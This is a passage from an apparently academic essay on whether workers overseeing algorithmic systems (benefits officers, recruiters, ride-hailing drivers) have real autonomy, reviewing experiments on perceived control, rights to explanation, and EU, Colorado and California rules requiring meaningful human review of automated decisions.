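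People with a single action could hardly make a mistake, because they only had to press it in time. They were faster and more accurate than the others, but they felt less autonomous. The researchers measured this by asking whether they could decide independently how to prevent crashes, and whether they were so restricted that they could hardly make their own decisions. Perceived autonomy differed little between the groups after the first drone, but after the fifth, the researchers' model estimates an average of about 4.1 on a seven-point scale for people with one action and 5.1 for people with two. People with one action also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six.

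Having four or six actions did not make people feel significantly more autonomous than having two. The researchers say designers could therefore remove dangerous options without making people feel useless, but they warn that companies might exploit this finding by offering pseudo-choices. The experiment did not test pseudo-choices, since anyone who picked the wrong action crashed the drone.

The officer has two buttons, like the people with two actions, but those people could see the wind speed and the nearest obstacle. The researchers varied how many options people had and gave everyone the same information. To test the officer's position, they would have to give everyone the same two buttons and show the file to only some. If officers without the file felt just as autonomous as those with it, the agency could not use its survey to check whether officers were able to judge claims.

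Among people with at least two actions, those who felt more autonomous also made more correct decisions, by about five percentage points for each extra point on the scale. This doesn't necessarily show that people can tell when they are really in control, because saving drones may have made them feel autonomous. Participants learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two statements was about preventing crashes.

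### Controls that do little or nothing

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested how little influence people will settle for when choosing whether to rely on an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. People were much more likely to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference how large an adjustment they could make. They seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much. The adjustments were small, but they did change the forecasts, and people who could make them produced better forecasts because they used the algorithm more.

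In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when they had settings for it, even though the settings had no effect. Vaccaro later worked on a new test, which Hsu, Koshy and colleagues report in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), and it found a much smaller effect. The 2018 result is therefore weak evidence that companies can reliably please people with fake controls.

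*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choice rarely made people more optimistic unless it really improved their chances. The researchers had expected to confirm a long-held view that choosing between identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same chance of winning, makes people feel more likely to win. When choice did make people more optimistic without improving their chances, some participants already believed that the options weren't identical, and choosing merely let them act on that belief.

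This is compatible with the drone results, because feeling that a decision is one's own differs from expecting it to turn out well. Someone can feel that she chose her lottery ticket without thinking it more likely to win. Similarly, the officer might feel that a refusal was her decision while doubting that her involvement made it more accurate.

Telling people they have influence may also have no effect on their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to review a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. The researchers led some of them to believe the system was learning from their feedback, although it never changed. This belief had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the system was or how much they trusted it. People who corrected the boxes themselves trusted it less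 than people who only marked its answers right or wrong, perhaps because correcting mistakes made them more noticeable.

The same researchers then had people adjust the word lists a system used to identify a text's topic, where the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. Adjusting the lists did not reduce trust, and participants thought the system was improving when it wasn't. So people can be wrong in either direction about whether their feedback makes a difference. These experiments measured trust rather than perceived autonomy, but an officer whose agency says that the AI "learns from your overrides" is in a similar position, because she can't tell from her own screen whether it does.

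People can also like a system without feeling in control of it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that chatbot users felt considerably more satisfied than in control, by 0.72 standard deviations. The paper suggests that users' corrections have too little effect, for example because a chatbot doesn't follow them in later conversations. A company that measured only satisfaction would miss this gap.

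### Explanations that make a decision feel less one's own

*The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining an AI's recommendations slightly reduced perceived autonomy, the opposite of what we would expect if information made people feel in charge. In the study, 557 business students faced a series of workplace decisions, such as whom to hire, each with an AI recommendation. Half saw only a brief recommendation, and the other half also saw six to eight bullet points of reasons. The students then rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision".

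On a five-point scale, perceived autonomy averaged 3.73 with the detailed reasons and 3.84 without them. This difference is too small and inconsistent to justify calling it a robust paradox, as Margondai and colleagues do. It is about a fifth of a standard deviation and was statistically significant in only two of the six individual scenarios they report. It reversed among students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity. When the researchers asked at the end how much autonomy people felt when working with AI in general, the two groups' answers were almost identical.

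Still, the result is easy to understand, because a list of eight good reasons can make it seem that the AI has already done the thinking and the person only has to approve the decision. That impression may be accurate, since a student who would have worked out her own reasons but reads the AI's instead has contributed less to the decision. She may also understand the decision better and be more aware of how much help she had.

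This need not contradict self-determination theory, which recommends giving people a rationale. The theory's rationale helps someone accept a task she has to do, while the AI's reasons are for giving a particular answer. Margondai and colleagues also gave the students more of the AI's reasoning but no new facts about the candidates or suppliers. A benefits officer who receives an applicant's file gains something to reason about, and might well feel more autonomous. The experiment gives an agency no reason to withhold the file, though it suggests that officers might not welcome longer explanations.

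### Recruiters who feel in control

The experiments lasted less than an hour and did not affect anyone's job. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025, all of whom used generative AI at work. They overwhelmingly felt that they controlled their hiring decisions, and they described the AI as a filter, a note-taker or a source of tips.

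Their descriptions of their work suggested that the AI had more influence than this. It wrote job descriptions, interview questions and rubrics for scoring candidates, and summarised what candidates said. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" because it shaped decisions before recruiters made them. One recruiter put AI summaries into candidates' files for the hiring manager. The full transcripts were available, but people very rarely read them.

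A hiring manager who reads such a summary may think hard about it and reach her own conclusion. But if the summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, nothing prompts her to look for it. Like the person in Keren and Lev's unresolved case, she can't allow for her ignorance because the question has never occurred to her. This is also why she can feel so confident, since she doesn't notice that anything is missing.

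Another recruiter used an AI agent to screen applicants, and could "almost blindly" move the ones it approved to an interview. The recruiter still felt in control, partly because "I am still the responsible one". Being responsible for a decision is a good reason to want control over it, but doesn't give someone that control, as the bank employees who had to explain loan decisions knew. The recruiter also pointed out that the bot did only what it was told. This is a better argument, because someone who sets sensible criteria and checks how the bot applies them does direct the overall screening. Without those checks, the recruiter can't tell whether the bot is following the instructions.

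Many recruiters also had little say in whether to use AI. One company's corporate goals for the following year included using it to be more productive. Other recruiters felt they had to use it because applicants were sending so many AI-written applications. Some no longer trusted polished résumés and relied on "vibe checks", their own sense of who would fit the company's culture. They saw this as the part of the job that AI couldn't do. This part may well have felt most like their own judgement, but it was also where they had the least evidence, and the researchers worry that it will bring back old biases.

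The interviews can't show how many hires the AI changed, because Surati and colleagues did not compare the recruiters' decisions with ones they made without it. A human assistant who writes job descriptions and summarises interviews also shapes what a manager decides. The recruiters weren't necessarily wrong to feel in control of the final choice, but most of them seem to have ignored how much the AI had already determined.

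### Accepting a trip without knowing where it goes

Ride-hailing drivers have had a more obvious reason to doubt that they are in charge. For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), Rosenblat and Stark followed Uber drivers' online forums from December 2014 to September 2015 and interviewed seven drivers. Uber's advertising promised drivers "total control", but they had about 15 seconds to accept a request, without seeing the destination or the fare. One driver complained that he might drive for 15 minutes to take someone half a mile.

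Short trips could pay very little. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber kept a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, so the driver got at most $3.20 and still had to pay for fuel. A driver who cancelled unprofitable trips risked losing access to the app, and Uber expected drivers to accept a high share of requests, such as 80% or 90%.

Drivers therefore lacked both the information to choose well and the freedom to use it. Suppose 30 of every 100 requests would lose a driver money, and she has to accept 80. If she can't tell the requests apart and refuses 20 at random, she avoids 6 of the bad ones on average. If the app shows her every fare and destination, she can refuse 20 of the bad ones but must still take the other 10. To avoid all 30, she needs both that information and permission to refuse 10 more requests.

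Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that hiding destinations can prevent drivers from discriminating against people in certain neighbourhoods. This is a good reason to withhold the information, at least until the driver accepts. But the platform is then deliberately limiting what drivers can decide, which is hard to reconcile with advertising total control. The drivers were not convinced by that advertising. None of those interviewed thought their work for Uber made them entrepreneurs, and one asked how the company could call a trip the driver's choice and then penalise refusals.

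Uber later introduced "upfront pricing" in some places. Under this system, drivers see in advance what a trip will pay, where it goes and roughly how long it will take (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2024, *Rideshare Transparency*). They can therefore compare the pay with the distance before accepting a trip. In areas that still used a "rate card", drivers learned what they had earned only after the trip.

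A driver still can't see much about how the system works. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues interviewed nine drivers in late 2023 and used a language model to analyse more than a million comments that drivers posted on Reddit from 2019 to 2022. The drivers wanted to know more about promotions, fares, routes and how the app assigns trips. With an upfront fare, a driver can tell whether a trip is worth taking, but not whether a better one is likely to follow or whether refusing it will affect what the app offers her next. In a job made up of quick, successive decisions, these facts about her alternatives can matter as much as the fare.

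Promotions caused particular trouble, and about 21% of transparency complaints were about understanding bonuses or qualifying for them. One interviewed driver described an offer of $200 for 40 rides that turned out to guarantee only a minimum of $200, so anyone who had already earned that much from those rides got nothing extra. The app explained this, but on a second page. Another driver had learned that a $19 bonus for driving to a busy area might drop to $8 before the driver got there.

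The numbers are rough. A check of the model's first step found that people had identified only 55% of the concerns it listed, although later steps filtered its output. People also tend to post on forums when they have something to complain about, and the apps may have changed since 2022. But the same problems came up in both the interviews and the comments.

Drivers who can't see a trip's destination and drivers who are misled about a bonus are ignorant in different ways. A driver who accepts a trip without seeing the destination knows she lacks this information and can decide whether the gamble is worthwhile. On Keren and Lev's account, this kind of ignorance doesn't invalidate her agreement. A driver who wrongly thinks the $200 comes on top of her fares can't allow for the risk, because she doesn't know about it. She may feel more in charge than the first driver because she thinks she has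 found a good deal and made a plan to get it.

### When the promise of autonomy causes frustration

The recruiters were largely content, but people who notice a gap between promised and actual control may resent it. *Autonomy's Mirage* examines how perceived autonomy and dependence on the work together affect frustration and perceived fairness among crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms. It argues that promises of autonomy entice people into the work and often hide the reality underneath, and it concludes that "fauxtonomy" fuels frustration. If so, an arrangement that only looks like autonomy can eventually undermine the good feelings it was supposed to produce.

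Autonomy can also help crowdworkers cope. In *Understanding the viability conundrum in online crowdwork*, van Zoonen and Sivunen used data from 581 crowdworkers and found that relying on the income and thinking the pay inadequate made the work harder to sustain, but that autonomy buffered workers against these pressures. This need not conflict with the finding about frustration, because workers benefit from being free to turn down bad tasks if they can afford to do so. Those who need every payment have that freedom only in theory and may find the talk of autonomy insulting.

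Interviews with 14 Korean crowdworkers support this explanation. According to *The Experiences of Autonomy and Constraints of Crowdworkers*, when work was plentiful and well paid, the workers accepted less autonomy and poor conditions to earn as much as possible. When there was less work and it paid less, they were more likely to choose tasks that gave them more autonomy. The study attributes these changes partly to pay and the supply of work, and partly to information that platforms have and workers lack. So a worker's autonomy can change considerably within a few months even if the platform's interface stays the same.

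People can be dependent and still satisfied. *Dual effects of economic dependence* (2025) found that platform workers who were more dependent tended to have less autonomy, which was associated with lower satisfaction, but also more emotional commitment to the platform, which was associated with higher satisfaction. A worker with little autonomy could therefore be satisfied because she felt attached to the platform. Learning about her autonomy requires a separate question, and her answer would show only how much autonomy she feels she has.

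### Drivers who find real choices

Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, studied ride-hailing drivers for seven years and found that many liked the work and felt they had choices in it. Cameron distinguishes two ways they dealt with algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price and evaluate their work. Some drivers generally followed the app's suggestions. Others tried to manipulate it, for example by switching it off and on or by declining several rides in a row, hoping to raise the price. Both groups came to see themselves as skilful.

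In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Is algorithmic management too controlling?*, Cameron says that a driver who completes a dozen rides in a shift may interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Each interaction offers a small but "very real" choice. This is a serious objection to the view that drivers' sense of control is an illusion. A driver who decides to head for the airport or stop for the night uses her own judgement, and the decision affects what she earns.

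But the choices are narrow, and they help the company by keeping drivers online. Cameron thinks they can hide deeper problems with the work, and calls the result a "good bad job", one that people enjoy even though its structure is bad for them. In the later *Selling the self*, Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) write that platform workers' experience is often nothing like that of the flourishing entrepreneur platforms celebrate.

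Whether these drivers have autonomy depends on the decision. A driver may have genuine autonomy over when she works but little over which trips she takes, and the platform alone decides how much it pays. Making many decisions about when to work can make her feel in control of the other decisions too. This may be how a hundred small choices produce so much satisfaction. It can happen without anyone deceiving her, and most of what she believes about each choice could be true.

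Her tactics also depend on information she has to gather for herself. If she declines three rides and the price goes up, she may conclude that declining worked, although the price may have risen because a concert had just ended nearby. The effects of the app's own settings are also hard to judge. One driver in Nagaraj Rao and colleagues' study used a filter to get rides towards the airport and found that it usually worked. Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers Think They Work For Themselves. They Don’t* (2022) describes a Lyft driver, Alex Tonsky, who switched on a similar setting to get rides towards home on an evening when he felt the app was working against him. If no such ride appears, a driver can't easily tell whether nobody was going that way or the setting had done very little.

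People who have no official way to influence a system sometimes find an unofficial one. *Give Me a Choice* cites a case study of loan officers whose main task was to enter information into an AI system and pass on its decisions. They began to manipulate the information to change the results. This gave them back some control, and they knew their customers. But the bank now had false records, and the officers had to guess how the system would respond to the altered information.

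### Can alternatives make up for missing information?

Taxi drivers in Oslo have a different source of independence. Oppegaard (2026), in *Dependence and non-intervention*, found through extensive fieldwork that the platforms' management was opaque, unpredictable and impossible to negotiate with. Yet drivers emphasised their flexibility and did not necessarily feel controlled. One reason is that they could work for several platforms or find passengers elsewhere, so they did not depend on any one company. Another is that the platforms acted mainly through the market and did not interfere directly in how people drove.

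The platforms still had a lot of power. In *Platformization as subsumption* (2023), Oppegaard describes how they control the number of rides, drivers' earnings and who can be excluded. A driver in Oslo might know no more about any of this than a driver in Savannah did, but she could find work elsewhere.

This can partly replace information, because a person can judge an arrangement by its results without understanding how it works. Suppose a driver uses two apps and tracks her earnings and costs. After a month, she finds that one leaves her with 150 kroner an hour and the other with 190. She has a good reason to favour the second app even if she doesn't know how either sets its fares. If it later cuts her pay, she will notice and can switch back. Like the client who can dismiss her lawyer, she doesn't need to follow every step to have some control over the relationship.

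Alternatives work this way only when people can compare them. The driver needs a month of records, including fuel and time spent waiting. She must also be able to switch without being penalized, which she can't do if an app reserves its best trips for drivers who accept nearly everything. And the apps must differ in the respect that matters. If both hide destinations, she can respond to a pattern of bad trips by choosing the app that pays better on average, but she would need to know the destination to avoid a particular half-mile trip.

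A driver who is free to leave any one platform may still depend on platform driving for a living. In an earlier article, *A step up?* (2024), Oppegaard reports that Oslo drivers saw driving as one of very few jobs open to them in Norway. They also saw it as an improvement, with comfortable conditions and no boss watching them, although the long hours frustrated them. If autonomy requires an adequate range of options, as Raz thought, a choice between taxi apps may not provide that range.

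Even so, the Oslo drivers' feeling of control seems better founded than the recruiters', because the drivers could leave and the platforms had to take that into account. This suggests that surveys could ask more useful questions than whether people feel in charge. They could ask what people would do if the system started treating them badly, how they would find out that it had, and what would happen to them if they refused to go along with it. It is important for an agency to know if an officer feels fully in control but can't answer the second question.

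Alternatives are a much poorer substitute for information for the officer than for the driver. The driver sees her own earnings fall, but the officer doesn't see what happens to an applicant after a refusal, so she can't learn from results which system to trust. She could perhaps find a job at another agency, which would make her less afraid of her supervisor and might help her object to a bad system, but it wouldn't tell her whether an applicant qualifies for the money. The applicant will soon find out what the decision has cost her, but she usually can't take her claim to another agency.

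## Who owes people this information, and what does the law require?

The applicant needs information from the agency to learn why she lost her benefits and whether she can do anything about it, while the officer needs enough information to judge the claim. Philosophers who defend a right to explanation have mostly had the applicant in mind. Several recent laws also set conditions that the officer's review must meet.

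### Two background checks

In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham's chapter "What We Informationally Owe Each Other" is about people subject to automated decisions. Catherine Taylor, who lived in Arkansas and had no criminal history, lost a job at the Red Cross because ChoicePoint, a screening company, confused her with an Illinois woman of the same name who faced a drug charge. ChoicePoint could have distinguished the two women by Catherine's address and Social Security number, which it had on file but didn't use in its "instant" report. The company then refused to correct the mistake, and she found at least ten other companies reporting false information about her.

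Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Her apartment complex screened him with a product called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, offence or outcome. The manager turned him down, although no court had ever convicted him of a crime.

That manager was in nearly the same position as the benefits officer, with only a name and a result. Without more details, the manager could not judge the application and Carmen could not contest the refusal, whereas Catherine at least knew which charge she had to disprove.

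### Acting on information and making sense of it

Rubel and colleagues think that Catherine and Carmen suffered an informational wrong as well as a material one. They explain the informational wrong in terms of two kinds of agency: practical agency, the ability to act on one's own plans and values, and cognitive agency, the ability to understand important parts of one's life.

Their principle of informed practical agency gives a person a claim to information about a decision system if the system has restricted what she can do and seriously affected an important part of her life, and if the information would help her correct or reduce those effects. Her claim is stronger if the system makes errors and is presented as judging her on things she is responsible for, such as crimes. Knowing about the false drug charge was of limited use to Catherine while ChoicePoint refused to remove it, so a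 further principle gives people a claim to correct false data.

Cognitive agency supports a claim to information even when a person can't change anything. Carmen learned the reason for the refusal too late to do anything meaningful about it, but she still had an interest in knowing what had happened to her family. She would need less detail for this than for an appeal. It might be enough to learn that an automated system had run the check, that hardly anyone regulates such systems, and that this one didn't factor in her son's condition. Rubel and colleagues compare withholding such facts to telling a kind lie, which the philosopher Thomas Hill thought could affront someone's autonomy even if it didn't change what she did.

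Strong enough opposing reasons can outweigh any of these claims. The principles also leave open who should receive the information. Rubel and colleagues suggest that Catherine might have a claim to have her employer informed about the faults in ChoicePoint's system.

The benefits officer has some claim to this information, since Rubel and colleagues say that a supervisor who doesn't provide what an employee needs for her job fails to respect her practical agency. But the applicant may also have a claim to have her file seen by the officer. The applicant's claim seems weightier, because she could lose her home, while the officer loses some control over her work. The applicant's claim also doesn't depend on whether ignorance makes the officer's decision less autonomous, so someone who accepts the Revisionary View can still hold that the applicant is owed a decision by someone who has read the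 evidence.

### Self-advocacy and alienation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a related argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), based on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to an institution's decision-makers. This interest matters most in institutions that are hierarchical and hard to avoid. For example, a person who needs help with her rent usually has only one benefits agency, whereas a customer who dislikes a shop can go elsewhere.

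To advocate for themselves, people need to know an institution's rules so that they can plan, and how it reached a decision so that they can challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh argues that this requires explaining both which rules produced an outcome and what is supposed to justify those rules. If the agency tells an applicant only that her payslip was missing, she can send it in. If it also explains why a missing payslip counts against people, she can point out that the rule makes no sense for workers like her, whose employers don't issue payslips.

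In *Freedom at Work* (2022), Vredenburgh argues that explanations are also valuable whatever people do with them. Work takes up a large part of most people's lives, and they need to understand how their workplace is organised and what it is for to decide how to regard it. Opaque software can prevent this and leave workers alienated. An officer who approves 320 refusals a day, without knowing why the system recommends them or what happens to the applicants, can't tell whether she is protecting public money or helping to cut off people who qualify. So she has no good basis for deciding whether to be proud of the job, try to change it or leave.

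The argument from alienation supports telling the officer about the system's purpose, its main rules and its results, but it gives much less support to her reading any particular file. Large organisations have always been opaque in some ways to the people in them. A postal clerk doesn't know what is in the letters, but few would call her alienated for that reason, since she knows what the post is for and roughly how it works. The applicant's interest in a correct decision is a better reason for the officer to read a particular file.

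### Cost, trade secrets and gaming

Rubel and colleagues consider the objection that providing information is expensive and most people would never use it. They reply that few patients refuse treatment after hearing about its risks, yet doctors still owe them the information. They also accept that cost can count against a claim. Someone whose music app recommends a bad song has no claim based on practical agency, while insurance premiums and air fares are borderline cases. Someone denied benefits clearly has such a claim.

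Businesses also worry about trade secrets. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to a Colorado proposal that would let people see the scores a system gave them. Crenshaw argues that people could use the scores to reverse-engineer a company's model, which would help competitors and fraudsters. One score reveals very little about a model, but someone who collected thousands of scores and the data behind them might learn a good deal.

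Rubel and colleagues think that counterfactual explanations can often give people what they need without exposing the model, but Barocas and colleagues warned that such explanations may leave out what mattered most. Another solution is to have a neutral party examine the information, an approach the EU's Court of Justice took in a 2025 ruling. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

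Without an arrangement like this, a company can decide for itself whether its claim to secrecy is valid. Zhang (2024) notes in *Demystifying Technology for Policymaking* that ride-hailing companies' claims of trade secrecy have made it hard to get the data needed to analyse how their practices affect drivers.

Only some kinds of information help people game the system. If applicants learn that a missing payslip leads to refusals, they will send their payslips, which is what the agency wants. But if they learn that the agency investigates deposits above a certain amount, people who are cheating will keep their deposits just below that amount. The agency has a good reason to keep the amount from the public.

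Secrecy and gaming are weak reasons to withhold information from the officer. The agency already trusts her to grant claims, and it can require her to protect the vendor's secrets as it would an applicant's medical history. Staffing is a more serious objection. At ten minutes a file, reading each day's 320 recommended refusals would take more than 53 hours, so the agency would need almost seven officers instead of one.

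### When does a human decision count as one in Europe?

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rubel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Kaminski, who points out that "based solely" is vague. On a narrow reading, any human involvement, even rubber-stamping, would take a decision outside the article. The agency could then avoid Article 22 just by giving the officer two buttons.

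European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply a system's output without any real influence on the result. The oversight has to be meaningful, not "just a token gesture", and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The decision also has to be informed, since that person should consider all the relevant data.

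Guidelines aren't binding law, but courts have taken a similar approach. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement had been much more than symbolic. It treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

Later that year, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning might apply to a system whose recommendations officers almost always approve. The recommendation itself would then count as the decision, whatever the officer did afterwards.

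Article 22 does, however, allow fully automated decisions if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes them necessary, or if national or EU law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. A country could therefore allow its benefits agency to automate refusals. The agency would have to rely on that authorisation and provide the safeguards, and could no longer claim that an officer had made the decisions.

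### Oversight under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are classed as high-risk. The developer must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. The agency using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

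These provisions require the officer to know a lot about the system, but they don't expressly require her to see the applicant's file. A lawyer could argue that nobody can correctly interpret a recommendation to refuse a claim without knowing anything about it. The agency's lawyer could reply that the officer has taken a course on the software and read the manual. An officer who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one can hardly oversee the system effectively, so the first argument seems better, although the agency might not have to answer it for years.

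The Act also requires employers to notify workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them. Organisations must inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when the decision isn't solely automated, so the agency couldn't avoid it by having an officer press a button.

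The officer gains little from the duty to notify workers, because it covers people whom a high-risk system is used to manage or assess, and she uses the system to assess somebody else. If she needs the file, she has to rely on the agency's duty to support her oversight.

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. McClune (2026) writes in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that most global companies now have until December 2027. The right to an explanation is tied to the same class of systems, so it is unlikely to help many people before then. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they were already using comply. McClune complains that nobody explains exactly how to provide a competent overseer or who that person should be. At many companies, the role goes to senior staff who were let go and now work as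 contractors, supervising the software that replaced them.

### What platforms must tell workers

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, including the ride-hailing drivers who had to accept trips without knowing the destination.

Platforms must tell these workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data the systems use, and which factors matter most. A driver should therefore be able to learn whether refusing trips affects which ones she is offered later. But the directive doesn't expressly require platforms to show her each trip's destination, so she might understand the system better and still have to decide whether to accept the next trip without knowing where it goes.

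That gap could matter a great deal in practice. Zhang describes a loyalty programme in which drivers who reach Uber's higher tiers get more information about trips, along with perks such as discounts, but can lose their tier if they cancel too many trips. These drivers therefore get the information they need to choose well partly as a reward for not cancelling too often.

The directive is stricter about decisions that could end someone's work. A human must decide whether to suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. It must also employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee its systems and override their decisions.

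The directive requires a human to decide whether to suspend a driver but doesn't specify what that person has to read first. On its own, this requirement would be easy to meet by having someone click a button. But the duty to give reasons makes an uninformed decision risky, because someone who never looked at the evidence will struggle to write a precise and well-supported reply when the driver objects.

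The directive also protects the people who oversee the systems from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing so. Few other rules address the fear of disagreeing so directly. Under a rule like this, the doctor who follows a risk score to keep her licence, or the officer who approves refusals to please her supervisor, would have more reason to use her own judgement.

### Colorado presumes that a score matters

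Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The areas covered include jobs, housing, loans, healthcare, essential government services and public benefits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

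It is hard to prove that a score affected a decision, since even the person who made the decision may not know. Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November that address this by shifting the burden of proof. Under the main provision, a system's score, rank or recommendation about a person is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the organisation reviews it "before or during the decision-making process" (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

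The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output, had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so, had the authority to carry out her own review, and had expertise in the subject. It can also show that it has made a decision against the system's output.

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has no evidence to rebut it with. Staney writes that most hiring teams couldn't prove today that their reviews were real, because they have tracked how fast recruiters make decisions but never how they reach them.

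The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the presumption, which an October draft applied when a reviewer had seen an output and the outcome was consistent with that output. Crenshaw objects that this "penalizes accuracy", because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software comes under suspicion for agreeing with it.

Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, since a reviewer can read every file and happen to agree with the system. But the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has it. An applicant can't find out what the reviewer read. The reviewer in Crenshaw's example should be able to show her notes, as long as her employer gave her time to take them.

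CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wanted the rules to presume that the law doesn't cover general-purpose AI tools when a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. The benefits officer has full authority to grant or refuse a claim, so her agency would be presumed exempt if it used a general-purpose model and showed her its answer above two buttons, one to grant the claim and one to refuse it.

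An employer could produce the evidence about overrides that Colorado considers by having someone reject an occasional recommendation at random. It would be safer to give most weight to what the decision-maker read and how much time she had.

Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, compared the two standards that Colorado proposed in August and concluded that the second would be easier for companies to satisfy. According to Crenshaw, the October draft used the second standard. Even so, the adopted list of evidence nearly describes what a person needs to judge a recommendation for herself.

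### What happens once the law applies

The presumption only determines whether a system is covered. An organisation that uses a covered system owes people information. According to Staney, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the system's role within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it.

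The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, shows how detailed these explanations might be. A company would have to name the principal reasons for its decision, such as a credit score and length of employment, and disclose any risk score that was among them. Saying only that it had applied its internal standards wouldn't be enough. It would also have to describe what any human reviewer did. In the draft's example, a landlord tells a tenant that she must pay a higher deposit because software put her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100.

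The same draft would have required developers to give their customers a meaningful understanding of a system's known limitations and of when not to use it. A developer that withheld something as a trade secret would have had to cite its legal authority for doing so and supply enough information in another form. An agency then couldn't claim not to know about its system's faults just because the vendor refused to discuss them.

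Oddly, a rejected applicant may lose her right under this law to an explanation and a second review if the organisation reviews her case properly and can prove it, because the system then no longer counts as a material influence. That is defensible if her case really was reviewed independently. But she might reasonably want to know that the reviewer was shown a score, even if the reviewer says they ignored it, since people are poor judges of what influenced them.

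Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement of these requirements has been suspended since the AI company xAI sued in April over the law's predecessor. Staney adds that the suspension will last until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the adopted rules are not yet final. Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case, and organisations will have 60 days to fix a violation.

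### Corroboration in California

In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon told the US National Labor Relations Board that the company's software tracked warehouse workers' productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon later said supervisors could override the process. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) uses this episode to introduce SB 947, which California's governor signed on 30 September 2026.

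From 1 July 2027, Californian employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records, examples of the person's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. A supervisor's power to override the software would therefore not be enough to protect an employer like Amazon, because a reviewer would also have to look for supporting evidence.

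This requires an informed decision, but looking for evidence that supports a conclusion is different from reaching one's own. A reviewer who has to corroborate a low productivity score may stop when she finds a previous warning in the worker's file. If the same software generated that warning, she has counted the same evidence twice, much as the radiologists did when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as separate from their own. Interviewing the worker would be a better check, since it might reveal that the scanner was broken or that the worker had been helping an injured colleague.

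SB 947 also requires employers to tell workers afterwards that they relied primarily on such a system, and to describe the data it used if the worker asks. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have required employers to tell workers about these systems in advance. Vredenburgh thinks self-advocacy requires knowing what to avoid beforehand as well as being able to contest a decision afterwards. Under SB 947, workers can contest a decision but may not know what to avoid. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under the law themselves.

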